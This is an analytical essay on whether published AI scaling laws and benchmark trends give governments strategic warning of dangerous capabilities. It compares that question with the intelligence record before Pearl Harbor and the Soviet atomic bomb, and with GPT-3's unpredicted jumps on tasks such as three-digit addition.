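# Whether public AI scaling trends give the strategic warning that intelligence services lacked

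## The claim, and what would count as a warning

Strategic warning is notice, well ahead of time, that a kind of danger is coming, without details of exactly when, where or in what form. It gives a government time to build defences, train people and draw up plans. Tactical warning is notice that a particular event is about to happen, specific enough to act on at once, for example by putting aircraft in the air that night. Scholars of surprise attack, among them Roberta Wohlstetter, Richard Betts and Erik Dahl, have spent decades asking why states so often had too little of one or the other.

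Since about 2020, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI does not pose this problem, or poses it in a much milder form. Attackers hide their preparations, whereas AI developers and the researchers around them publish the size of models, the computing power used to train them, and their test scores. If these figures follow regular curves, anyone who extends the curves can see dangerous capabilities coming. Much policy depends on whether this is right. Reliable forecasts would let governments prepare on a schedule, but a government that trusts unreliable ones will learn of a capability only when somebody uses it.

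### The claim and its holders

The strongest form of the argument starts from the fact that surprise attacks are hard to foresee because a general can change his plan if he learns that the other side has noticed his preparations. The relation between an AI model's size and its performance, however, is the same whether or not anyone is watching. An observer also doesn't need spies or a theory of anyone's intentions, because the inputs are enormous and hard to conceal, the results appear in papers and on leaderboards, and both have risen steadily for years. On this view, strategic warning about AI is available to everyone, and people who are surprised are at fault for missing it.

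Much of this is already in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. The hypothesis is that suitably designed neural networks become steadily more capable as developers train larger ones on more data with more computing power. Branwen wrote that "the predictability of scaling is striking" and that the progress of the preceding decade had been "easily predicted" by anyone who listened to the right people. Chief among them was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 projected from hardware prices that affordable machines to rival a human would arrive in the 2020s.

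The problem is that an official who wanted warning in 2010 would have had to pick out "the right people" from everyone else. By Branwen's own account, everyone who truly believed in deep learning then would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and the rest of the field dismissed them as fanatics. Branwen also only partly holds the claim. In the same essay, Branwen complains that AI researchers cannot say which achievements should cause alarm, and repeats the saying that there is "no fire alarm" for machines with human-level general intelligence.

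The fullest statement came four years later, in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and since founded an investment firm. The news site Axios's summary of the 165-page work, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), listed his advice to trust the trendlines first among ten takeaways. His method is to count orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute for the leading systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute, added about another half. He calls the combination effective compute, and he expected it to grow roughly 100,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4, about as much as it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4. From this he concluded that models able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 were "strikingly plausible".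 He wrote that this conclusion "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph" and that awareness of where AI was heading "isn't actually that hard".

Two steps in this argument do not come from the trend lines. The first is the inference from compute to ability. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but the forecast depends on it, because the trend shows only a 100,000-fold increase and not that the result will be able to do a researcher's work. The second step concerns what he calls "unhobbling", the gains that developers get from a finished model by training it further on human feedback, giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found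 such gains on its own set of tasks. The base model of GPT-4 scored 5 per cent, the version that OpenAI released scored 20 per cent, and later training, tools and supporting software raised the same base model's score to nearly 40 per cent. He considers these gains roughly comparable to those from compute and the hardest to quantify, so a large part of the progress he predicts has no published trend line.

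He acknowledges that internet text might run out, that the trends might break, and that the error bars are large. He defends the weaker claim that, given the trends, people must take the possibility seriously, which is close to what strategic warning means.

In the study of intelligence, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) make a version of the claim that covers technology in general. They write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, that academic papers, patents and commercial activity "provide ample early warning about new technologies in development", but that the hard part is sorting through this material for the developments that will matter most. They also review past surprises and find several causes. Attackers deceive, as Russia did when it passed off its build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as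 exercises. Observers dismiss the signs because they assume that the event will not happen, as American analysts did before the Tet Offensive of 1968. Leaders are busy with other things, as many were before COVID-19 despite repeated warnings of a pandemic. Agencies fail to pass on what they know, as before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Openness about AI removes most or all of the deception, but a public chart does not address the other causes, which lie with the people who receive the warning.

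The main doubt, though, is that the charts may not show when a dangerous capability will appear. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the "unexpected capabilities problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but its particular capabilities may not. Researchers have seen language models get better quite suddenly at tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although the paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether these "emergent" jumps are real. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do, and users go on finding new abilities after its release by attaching tools to it or asking it to reason in steps.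 If this is right, a government that watches a smooth public curve could get no warning of a sudden dangerous skill. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators should assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will be.

### What a scaling law predicts

The published curves measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Aschenbrenner reproduces, puts it at about 4 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate with a fivefold range, so describing such numbers as published can make them sound more certain than they are.

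Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

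A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates training loss to compute, model size or data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in each of these quantities, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range. This helps outside observers, who can estimate a model's size far more easily than its design.

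For compute the exponent is about 0.05, so that

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. Multiply the compute by ten and the loss changes by a factor of 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89: a cut of 11 per cent. The law rewards scale reliably but meanly.

| Training compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 21% |
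| 1,000 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

The other two quantities behave in much the same way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives exponents of about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, so doubling either one lowers the loss by only a few per cent. All of these exponents are fits to observations. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it "remains unclear" why the loss should follow a power law at all. The pattern may hold for a very long time, but without an explanation nobody can say beforehand where it will stop.

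Suppose the trend does hold. Using a formula with nearly the same exponent (0.048), Branwen calculated a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3. A successor with a thousand times the compute would reach about 1.24. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token would then rise from about 18 per cent to about 29 per cent. Branwen said he did not know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

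He could not have known from the formula. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the size of a drop is a poor guide to its importance. In Branwen's account of how a model learns, one that has learned only how often letters and spaces occur cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5, but still produces gibberish. Later in training, going from guessing "he" or "she" at random to always getting the pronoun right reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice that improvement, though it barely changes the average. The skills that worry governments, such as breaking into a computer network, matter for only a small share of the world's text, so a model could acquire one while its loss fell too little to attract attention. An 11 per cent cut in loss could reflect a new ability of this kind or only a minor improvement such as better spelling.

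The people who fitted the law knew this. Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) with Deep Ganguli and other colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It describes large models as a paradoxical combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. Because they helped develop the forecasting tool, their account of what it does not forecast deserves more weight than the claims of its enthusiasts.

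Readers of the same curve could also reach opposite conclusions. The online essay *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. The essay nevertheless predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast now looks wrong, but the falling loss could not have refuted it at the time, because the dispute was entirely about what a lower loss would mean for ability.

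Benchmarks are supposed to fill this gap. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models, and a score on programming problems is closer to measuring a skill than an average over text is. Aschenbrenner maintains that benchmark scores rise as regularly as loss falls, provided one finds the right way to plot them. If he is right, the claim is much stronger, because the trend then concerns things that people can do with a model. But designers can only include tasks they have thought of. Branwen noted that nothing in the standard language scores of 2020 would have led a reader to expect the range of what GPT-3 could write. A high score is also not a danger in itself, so someone has to argue how it would lead to harm in the world and say at what score that harm becomes likely.

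### Four questions

A rising line is therefore not yet a warning. For any AI capability that turned out to matter, one can ask:

1. Had anyone published a trend before the capability appeared?
2. Did the trend concern the capability that mattered?
3. How far off was the date it implied?
4. Did the people who had to decide know of it, and did they act?

To count as a public warning, a trend must be published before the event, because anyone can draw a smooth curve through results that are already in. A trend that only a company's staff can see may give the company warning, but it does not support a claim about what anyone can see. Aschenbrenner observes that the leading companies have stopped publishing how efficient their algorithms are and keep their research on the shortage of data private.

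A strategic warning must specify the kind of danger, but it may leave out the time, place and form. "Models will predict text better in two years" fails this standard. "Within about two years models will be able to find and exploit flaws in software without human help" would meet it, though a tactical warning would also have to identify the model and the target. It is fair to judge public trends by the strategic standard, since their defenders promise only strategic warning.

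If a capability arrives before its forecast date, the people responsible may have no time left to prepare, and if it arrives long after, they may have stopped listening. Langan Riekhof and Lin count warnings that came too early among the reasons decision makers are surprised. The tolerable error depends on how much notice the trend gave and how long the response takes. A one-year error matters far more to a government that had eighteen months' notice than to one that had ten years'.

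Enthusiasts for trendlines most often skip the question of who must be warned. Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic surprise as the surprise of a decision maker responsible for policy on the matter. By that definition, a correct forecast on a blog doesn't prevent strategic surprise unless it reaches such a person. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that "barely anyone is pricing all this in", which suggests that not everyone could see the danger. Decision makers can also receive a good forecast and do nothing. In that case the fault is theirs, and Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that an emphasis on failures of warning lets policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction.

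## Pearl Harbor and the Soviet atomic bomb: what the intelligence services had and lacked

The claim about AI trends assumes that intelligence services lacked strategic warning in the past. Two events that surprised the United States in the 1940s can test this assumption, because the government has since released much of what its officials wrote beforehand. On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, nearly four years before the date that the CIA thought most probable.

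### What the Americans knew in 1941

American officers had long considered the possibility of an attack on the base. When they played out a war with Japan at the Naval War College, the team playing Japan began by sending carrier aircraft against Pearl Harbor (Copple 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). On 30 December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, a naval commander in Hawaii, told his superiors that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there.

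Less than four weeks later, on 24 January 1941, Secretary of the Navy Frank Knox wrote to the Secretary of War that if war came, it was "easily possible" that Japan would open it with a surprise attack on the fleet or the base at Pearl Harbor. In the letter, preserved as the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit No. 40 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Knox listed six dangers in order of importance and probability, with bombing from the air first and torpedo planes second. He expected between two and twelve squadrons flying from carriers.

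This is more specific than strategic warning has to be, since Knox named the place and form of an attack as well as the kind of danger. The Army had only 36 fighters on Oahu, the island where the base lies, and it relied on lookouts and on sound detectors with a range of four miles. Knox asked for more fighters and anti-aircraft guns, a warning network, joint plans and a joint exercise at least once a week. He expected the island to have radar with a range of 100 miles by late summer, and the Army had working radar there by December.

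American codebreakers were meanwhile reading Japan's diplomatic cipher, known as Purple. A later Navy inquiry found that Washington did not send the decoded messages themselves to the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor (*Section III. Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*). The Chief of Naval Operations did draw on them for some of his warnings to the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel. Two other intercepts would have interested Kimmel a great deal. *On the Role of Intelligence in the Pacific Theater* (Zhao, 2023) reports that Japan's foreign ministry asked its Honolulu consulate in October 1941 for detailed information on the warships at anchor in Hawaii, and a month later asked for such reports twice a week. The agencies in Washington passed neither message to Hawaii, because they thought an attack there unrealistic.

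On 27 November the Chief of Naval Operations sent Kimmel the dispatch that is now the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). He called it "a war warning" and told Kimmel to expect "an aggressive move by Japan" within days. He named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and perhaps Borneo as possible targets. Copple quotes the dispatch as cautioning against a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", which would have covered Hawaii, but the dispatch does not contain those words. The Navy had directed its commanders' attention to Southeast Asia, and Japan did attack the Philippines and land on the Kra Peninsula at the start of the war.

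By Copple's account, Japanese forces changed their radio call signs three days later. The strike force sailed in radio silence while stations on shore sent false traffic to mislead anyone tracking the carriers. Lieutenant Commander Edward Layton, an American naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, assumed that carriers he could not hear were still in home waters. The Navy also learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, often a sign that a country expects to abandon its embassies within days, but it did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii.

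At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December, an Army radar picked up aircraft approaching Oahu. The lieutenant on duty told the two privates operating it to disregard them because they were American B-17 bombers coming from the mainland. The attack began at 7:55. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025) describes how Japanese pilots found the Army's planes standing in rows, wing to wing. This arrangement helped protect the planes from saboteurs, whom the Army had been expecting, but left them badly exposed to bombers.

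The Americans knew that war was days away, and for ten months the Navy had had a fair description of how it might begin. They did not know the date of the attack, that Hawaii was the target, or where the carriers were.

### Noise, disbelief or lack of precision

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), where most discussions start, calls the evidence that pointed to the coming attack signals, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. She argues that American officials had enough signals but could not tell them from the noise at the time, and that the distinction looks easy only to people who know what happened next. The Honolulu intercepts seem sinister now, but in October 1941 an analyst could have taken them for routine intelligence gathering by a rival navy. True information can also be noise. The troop movements behind the warning of 27 November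 were preparations for real invasions, which made them more effective at drawing attention away from Hawaii.

Hindsight also affects participants' memories. On 30 December 1941, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote that he had advised planners to assume Japan would attack by surprise, possibly at several points at once (Hull, 1941). He may well have done so, but he wrote this three weeks after Pearl Harbor, so his letter is weaker evidence than the one Knox wrote ten months before the attack.

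Drawing on the German, Japanese, Korean and Arab-Israeli wars of the mid-twentieth century, Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack* that intelligence services do warn, and that attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe them. His most striking example is Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but thought he could prevent it by taking no defensive measure that might look provocative.

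Pearl Harbor fits Betts's argument less neatly. American leaders believed that war was coming and told their commanders so, but they did not believe that Hawaii would be attacked. Intelligence staff in Washington already shared that disbelief and held back the Honolulu intercepts because of it. Betts's argument still holds if it is extended from politicians to everyone who handles intelligence. More evidence does little good once the people handling it have ruled out the event it points to.

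Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disagrees with Wohlstetter more directly. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) rejects the usual explanation that warnings get lost in noise and analysts fail to piece them together. He argues that strategic warning of Pearl Harbor was plentiful but too general to act on. In his view, a defence succeeds when it has precise tactical intelligence and commanders willing to listen. Hawaii did not have enough of either, partly because senior officers did not yet trust codebreaking or radio traffic analysis, which were both fairly new.

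Dahl supports this by comparing the failure with a success. In the spring of 1942 HYPO, the codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor, learned that Japan was preparing a large operation against a place coded AF. HYPO knew that AH stood for Oahu and that the other codes beginning with A stood for places near Hawaii, so it concluded that AF was Midway, a Pacific atoll with an American garrison. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, was not convinced. He thought the target might be Oahu or even the West Coast, and that the radio traffic might be a deception. Senior officials in Washington also had doubts.

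HYPO therefore proposed that the garrison at Midway falsely report over open radio that its desalination plant was in difficulty and that it was running short of water. The garrison did so, and the Americans then intercepted a Japanese message that AF was running low on water, confirming that AF meant Midway. By the end of May Nimitz had committed everything available to Midway, and in June his fleet ambushed the Japanese there. HYPO's prediction of where and when the enemy would appear was off by five miles and five minutes.

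The contrast does not settle which of Dahl's two conditions mattered more. At Midway there was both precise intelligence and a commander willing to act on it, and the first helped to produce the second, since Nimitz had doubts until the water message came in. He also had a recent reason to trust his codebreakers, because intercepts had led him to send two carriers to the Coral Sea in time to meet a Japanese offensive. And the country had been at war for six months, so nobody needed persuading that Japan would attack. The boundary of tactical warning is also a little unclear here. Zhao, who draws on Dahl's work, counts the Honolulu intercepts as tactical warnings, which means that some tactical intelligence existed in 1941 but never left Washington.

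Jamie Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel who reviewed Dahl's book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reads its conclusion about conventional attacks as mainly about persuading commanders. In the terrorist cases, Dahl divides the blame more evenly between poor intelligence and inattentive officials. Sculerati suggests that the difference may be due to who receives the intelligence. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas law enforcement officials want evidence that will hold up in court and tend to disregard other information.

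Copple's lesson from Pearl Harbor is in tension with Dahl's. Copple argues that if commanders act only on precise warning, their habit of waiting for it is itself a danger. Kimmel and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, had several indications that something was coming but waited for information that would remove the ambiguity. Copple recalls a planning meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what "unambiguous warning" meant and came no closer to agreement.

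Copple's other main case is Israel in 1973. The Israeli army counted on 48 hours of clear notice before any Egyptian attack, enough to call up its reserves. Its intelligence staff relied on an informal checklist, the Concept, and assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough missiles to deter a counter-attack. So they watched the Egyptian airfields. Egypt thought its air force was too weak for the opening strike Israel expected, so it planned instead to send ground troops across the Suez Canal under cover of an annual exercise. Israel ordered a partial call-up on the morning the war began. A government that waits for a particular benchmark score before it acts on AI would be relying on a similar checklist.

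Copple wants military plans that can start from ambiguous warning. That seems right, but acting on such warning takes a lot of resources, and Copple says little about this. To have been ready in December based on Knox's letter alone, the forces in Hawaii would have had to keep up patrols and alerts for more than ten months without an attack.

### The Soviet bomb and its date

The American government assumed that other countries would build atomic weapons. When President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, he said that this "was to be expected" and quoted his own remark from nearly four years earlier that the essential theory was already widely known (Truman Library, 1949). The date of the first Soviet bomb was uncertain, and the CIA estimated it regularly. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates through the agency's files.

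| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The bomb exploded five days after the last of these. As Steury remarks, further analysis had made the projections more precise and less accurate.

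Later writers usually cite the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, dated 6 July 1948. In it, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have its first bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The test came about ten months before the first date and three years and ten months before the second. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum when they write that the test came "at least five years earlier" than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but the memorandum does not support that figure. They may have counted the five years from the date of the memorandum to mid-1953.

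Hillenkoetter, by contrast, understated the error. He told a congressional committee in October 1949 that it was an "error of a few months", which is true only if one counts from mid-1950. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reports that the committee's chairman then read out the estimates that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Milliken called the result a "very bad mis-estimate".

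Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. Many of the CIA's nuclear analysts had worked on the wartime American bomb project, and they at first hoped to follow Soviet progress mainly through published papers, much as outsiders now follow AI. But open discussion of the subject in the Soviet Union had stopped when the Second World War began, and by March 1948 the agency's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out. The analysts also did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. According to Burr, this espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

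Without direct evidence, the analysts extrapolated from their own country's experience. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then taken about 31 months to reach their first test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts set as the absolute lower limit. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, only about five months before this worst-case date.

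They abandoned it because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had taken control of the rich ores outside Soviet reach. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, and prewar geological surveys suggested there was little of it. Western export controls on equipment seemed to make a fast programme even less likely.

Good evidence against this view came from a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day, and by mid-January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced between 3 and 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nothing outside a nuclear programme could have used so much of it. At that rate, the Soviets could have been making as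 much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

In the same June 1947 report, the analysts noted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set the point aside because the estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. The reserve estimate was wrong, and by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Steury attributes the analysts' confidence to the old geological data, not to any Soviet programme of deception. He adds that the office responsible produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb.

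Better intelligence in the summer of 1949 did not change the forecast for the Soviet bomb. A State Department covering note described the estimate of 1 July as the first in which reliable intelligence backed up earlier "educated guesses". The evidence included a finished plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium. The committee behind the estimate still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later.

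Even after the explosion, analysts took time to recognize that it had happened. Burr relates in a later article that on 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. On 20 September, Hillenkoetter's own analysts repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date in a new paper.

Some officials had prepared without relying on the 1953 date. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Force the job of detecting foreign nuclear activity. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for this to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network was working routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters and set off the system's 112th alert. The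 previous 111 all had natural causes such as earthquakes. This modest precaution was ready in time because nobody had tied it to 1953. The expensive response came in April 1950, when the government report NSC 68 called for massive military spending to offset the Soviet bomb.

### What openness would have changed

Pearl Harbor and the Soviet atomic bomb were both failures of warning in some respects but not in others. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading warnings by degree on three criteria: whether the analysis was accurate, clear and timely; whether the warning reached the right people; and whether they accepted it and responded. Ikani applies these criteria to British warnings of COVID-19, American warnings of Russian interference in the 2016 election and the EU's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea, and finds that a warning can do well on one criterion and badly on another.

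| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Right about war within days, but the November warning left out Hawaii | Washington held back the Honolulu intercepts, and the Navy kept information from the Army | Commanders in Hawaii waited for something clearer |
| Midway, 1942 | Right about place, time and forces | Reached the commander | Nimitz doubted it until HYPO confirmed the target, then committed his fleet |
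| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Right about the weapon, nearly four years out on the most probable date | Reached the president, Congress and the armed services | The agencies that examined the 1948 estimate agreed with it |

The Soviet case does not fit easily with Betts's view that leaders fail to believe their intelligence services. The intelligence agencies of the State, Army and Air Force Departments concurred with the 1948 memorandum, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. But its date was wrong, so believing it would not have helped. A reader who trusted it would have concluded that the United States probably had five years before the first Soviet bomb, when it had less than fourteen months.

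Enemy concealment mattered in both cases. If Kimmel had known where the Japanese carriers were, he would hardly have left his fleet at anchor, and if the CIA had known the Soviet Union's uranium output and the extent of its spying, the estimate would surely have been much closer to the truth. People who rely on public AI trends are right that openness would remove a serious obstacle. But American officials kept the Honolulu intercepts from Hawaii, and the officer who dismissed the radar report came up with an innocent explanation without being deceived by the Japanese. The analysts of 1947 had the calcium figures but trusted their own geological assessment instead.

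Both surprises also came despite strategic warning. Knox had given it in January 1941, and Truman had spoken of other nations' ability to catch up nearly four years before the Soviet test. The intelligence services lacked tactical warning in 1941 and a reliable date in 1949. The Soviet bomb is the closer parallel to AI, because physics, like a scaling law, works the same way regardless of who is observing. Yet the date depended on uranium that the analysts could not see, stolen designs that they did not know about and a German factory whose output they explained away. Outsiders who try to predict when an AI capability will arrive also face hidden inputs, such as companies' unpublished efficiency gains.

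## GPT-3 and GPT-4: loss that was predicted, skills that were not

The CIA's analysts had to guess how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Forecasting GPT-3 seemed much easier, because OpenAI researchers had published a formula for doing so four months before they published the model. Newer systems have long since overtaken GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), but both are still good test cases because OpenAI published both the forecasts and the results.

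### How closely GPT-3 followed the law

When Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws in January 2020, their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They expected loss to keep falling along the same line for bigger models, but not forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Two of their formulas also contradicted each other at very large scales, where the compute formula predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed.

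"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its scaling laws would start to contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 9 × 10²³ operations, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also describes this point as "many orders of magnitude away". GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, a third of the estimate and within its margin of error, so the law predicting loss from compute could well have failed at that scale.

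*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models trained on the same quantity of text, from 125 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Loss followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with "only small deviations from the predicted curve". All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote this one, so the people who made the forecast went on to build the model that tested it.

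According to Brown and colleagues, Bisk and colleagues argued in April 2020 that expanding hardware and data, even by orders of magnitude, was "not the path forward". They cited public results on LAMBADA, a benchmark on which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Getting it right usually requires following the whole paragraph. Doubling model size between two recent record-holders had added only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 then scored 76 per cent, eight points above the record, and 86 per cent when given worked examples before the question.

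Those examples contributed a lot to the score. Without them, the prompt doesn't show that a LAMBADA answer must be exactly one word, so a language model spreads its probability over longer continuations that are also good English. A few fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear. With them, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters scored 78 per cent and beat the previous record-holder, which had 17 billion. Bisk and colleagues had extrapolated a real trend in benchmark scores, but the trend depended on a way of asking the question that soon changed.

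### Few-shot learning

Before GPT-3, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for a particular job, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the user puts a few examples into the prompt instead. To get a translation, the user types several English sentences, each followed by its French version, then one more English sentence, and the model continues with the French. It does this only by predicting what text comes next, and its parameters don't change. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as the model could take in at once.

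On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 71 per cent right in this way. The best fine-tuned system that also answered from memory scored about 61 per cent, and one that could search a library of documents scored 68.

GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, had shown weaker signs of this. It could translate a little between English and French, even though only about 10 megabytes of French remained in its training text after OpenAI filtered it to keep only English. It could also answer questions without fine-tuning, but badly, scoring 4 per cent on Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 scored 15 per cent on that test without examples and 30 per cent with them.

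In Wohlstetter's terms the 4 per cent was a signal, but at the time it must have looked like a failure. Only someone who already believed that the skill would grow with scale could have read it as early progress. Brown and colleagues suspected that it would grow. They reasoned that few-shot learning draws on many skills at once, and that it might therefore improve smoothly as models grow, as loss does. They presented GPT-3 as the test of this idea, so they published the hypothesis and the result together.

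GPT-3's new abilities surprised most of the field. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called them "surprising" and "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities "emerge merely from scaling model and training data size". GPT-3 works in much the same way as GPT-2, so a new design could not explain the difference. Several participants expected the trend to continue in much larger models, but they said so after they had seen GPT-3.

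### Accuracy in arithmetic, by size of model

Brown and colleagues averaged accuracy over 42 benchmarks and found that it rose steadily with model size, and faster when the prompt contained examples. They warned readers not to treat the average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. The results on individual tasks show why, and the table gives them as the percentage of correct answers with examples in the prompt.

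| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Words spelled backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
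| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100 | 80.4 | 0.44 |

A forecaster who had seen only the first six rows could easily have predicted the trivia score in the last row, since it goes up at every step. The forecaster would probably also have predicted, correctly, that no model could read words spelled backwards. By the same reasoning, the forecaster would have concluded that no model could do three-digit addition, but GPT-3 got four in five of those sums right. The loss fell smoothly across all eight models and did not indicate how the score on each task would change.

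The table doesn't show exactly where the skill appears, because Brown and colleagues trained nothing between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Two-digit addition improved sharply earlier, between 6.7 billion and 13 billion, so each kind of sum seems to have its own threshold. The 13-billion-parameter model scored only 8 per cent on three-digit sums, but that was nine times the score of a model half its size. Only people at OpenAI could have noticed this late hint before GPT-3 existed.

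To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. The model's errors often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent on four-digit sums and below 10 per cent on five-digit ones.

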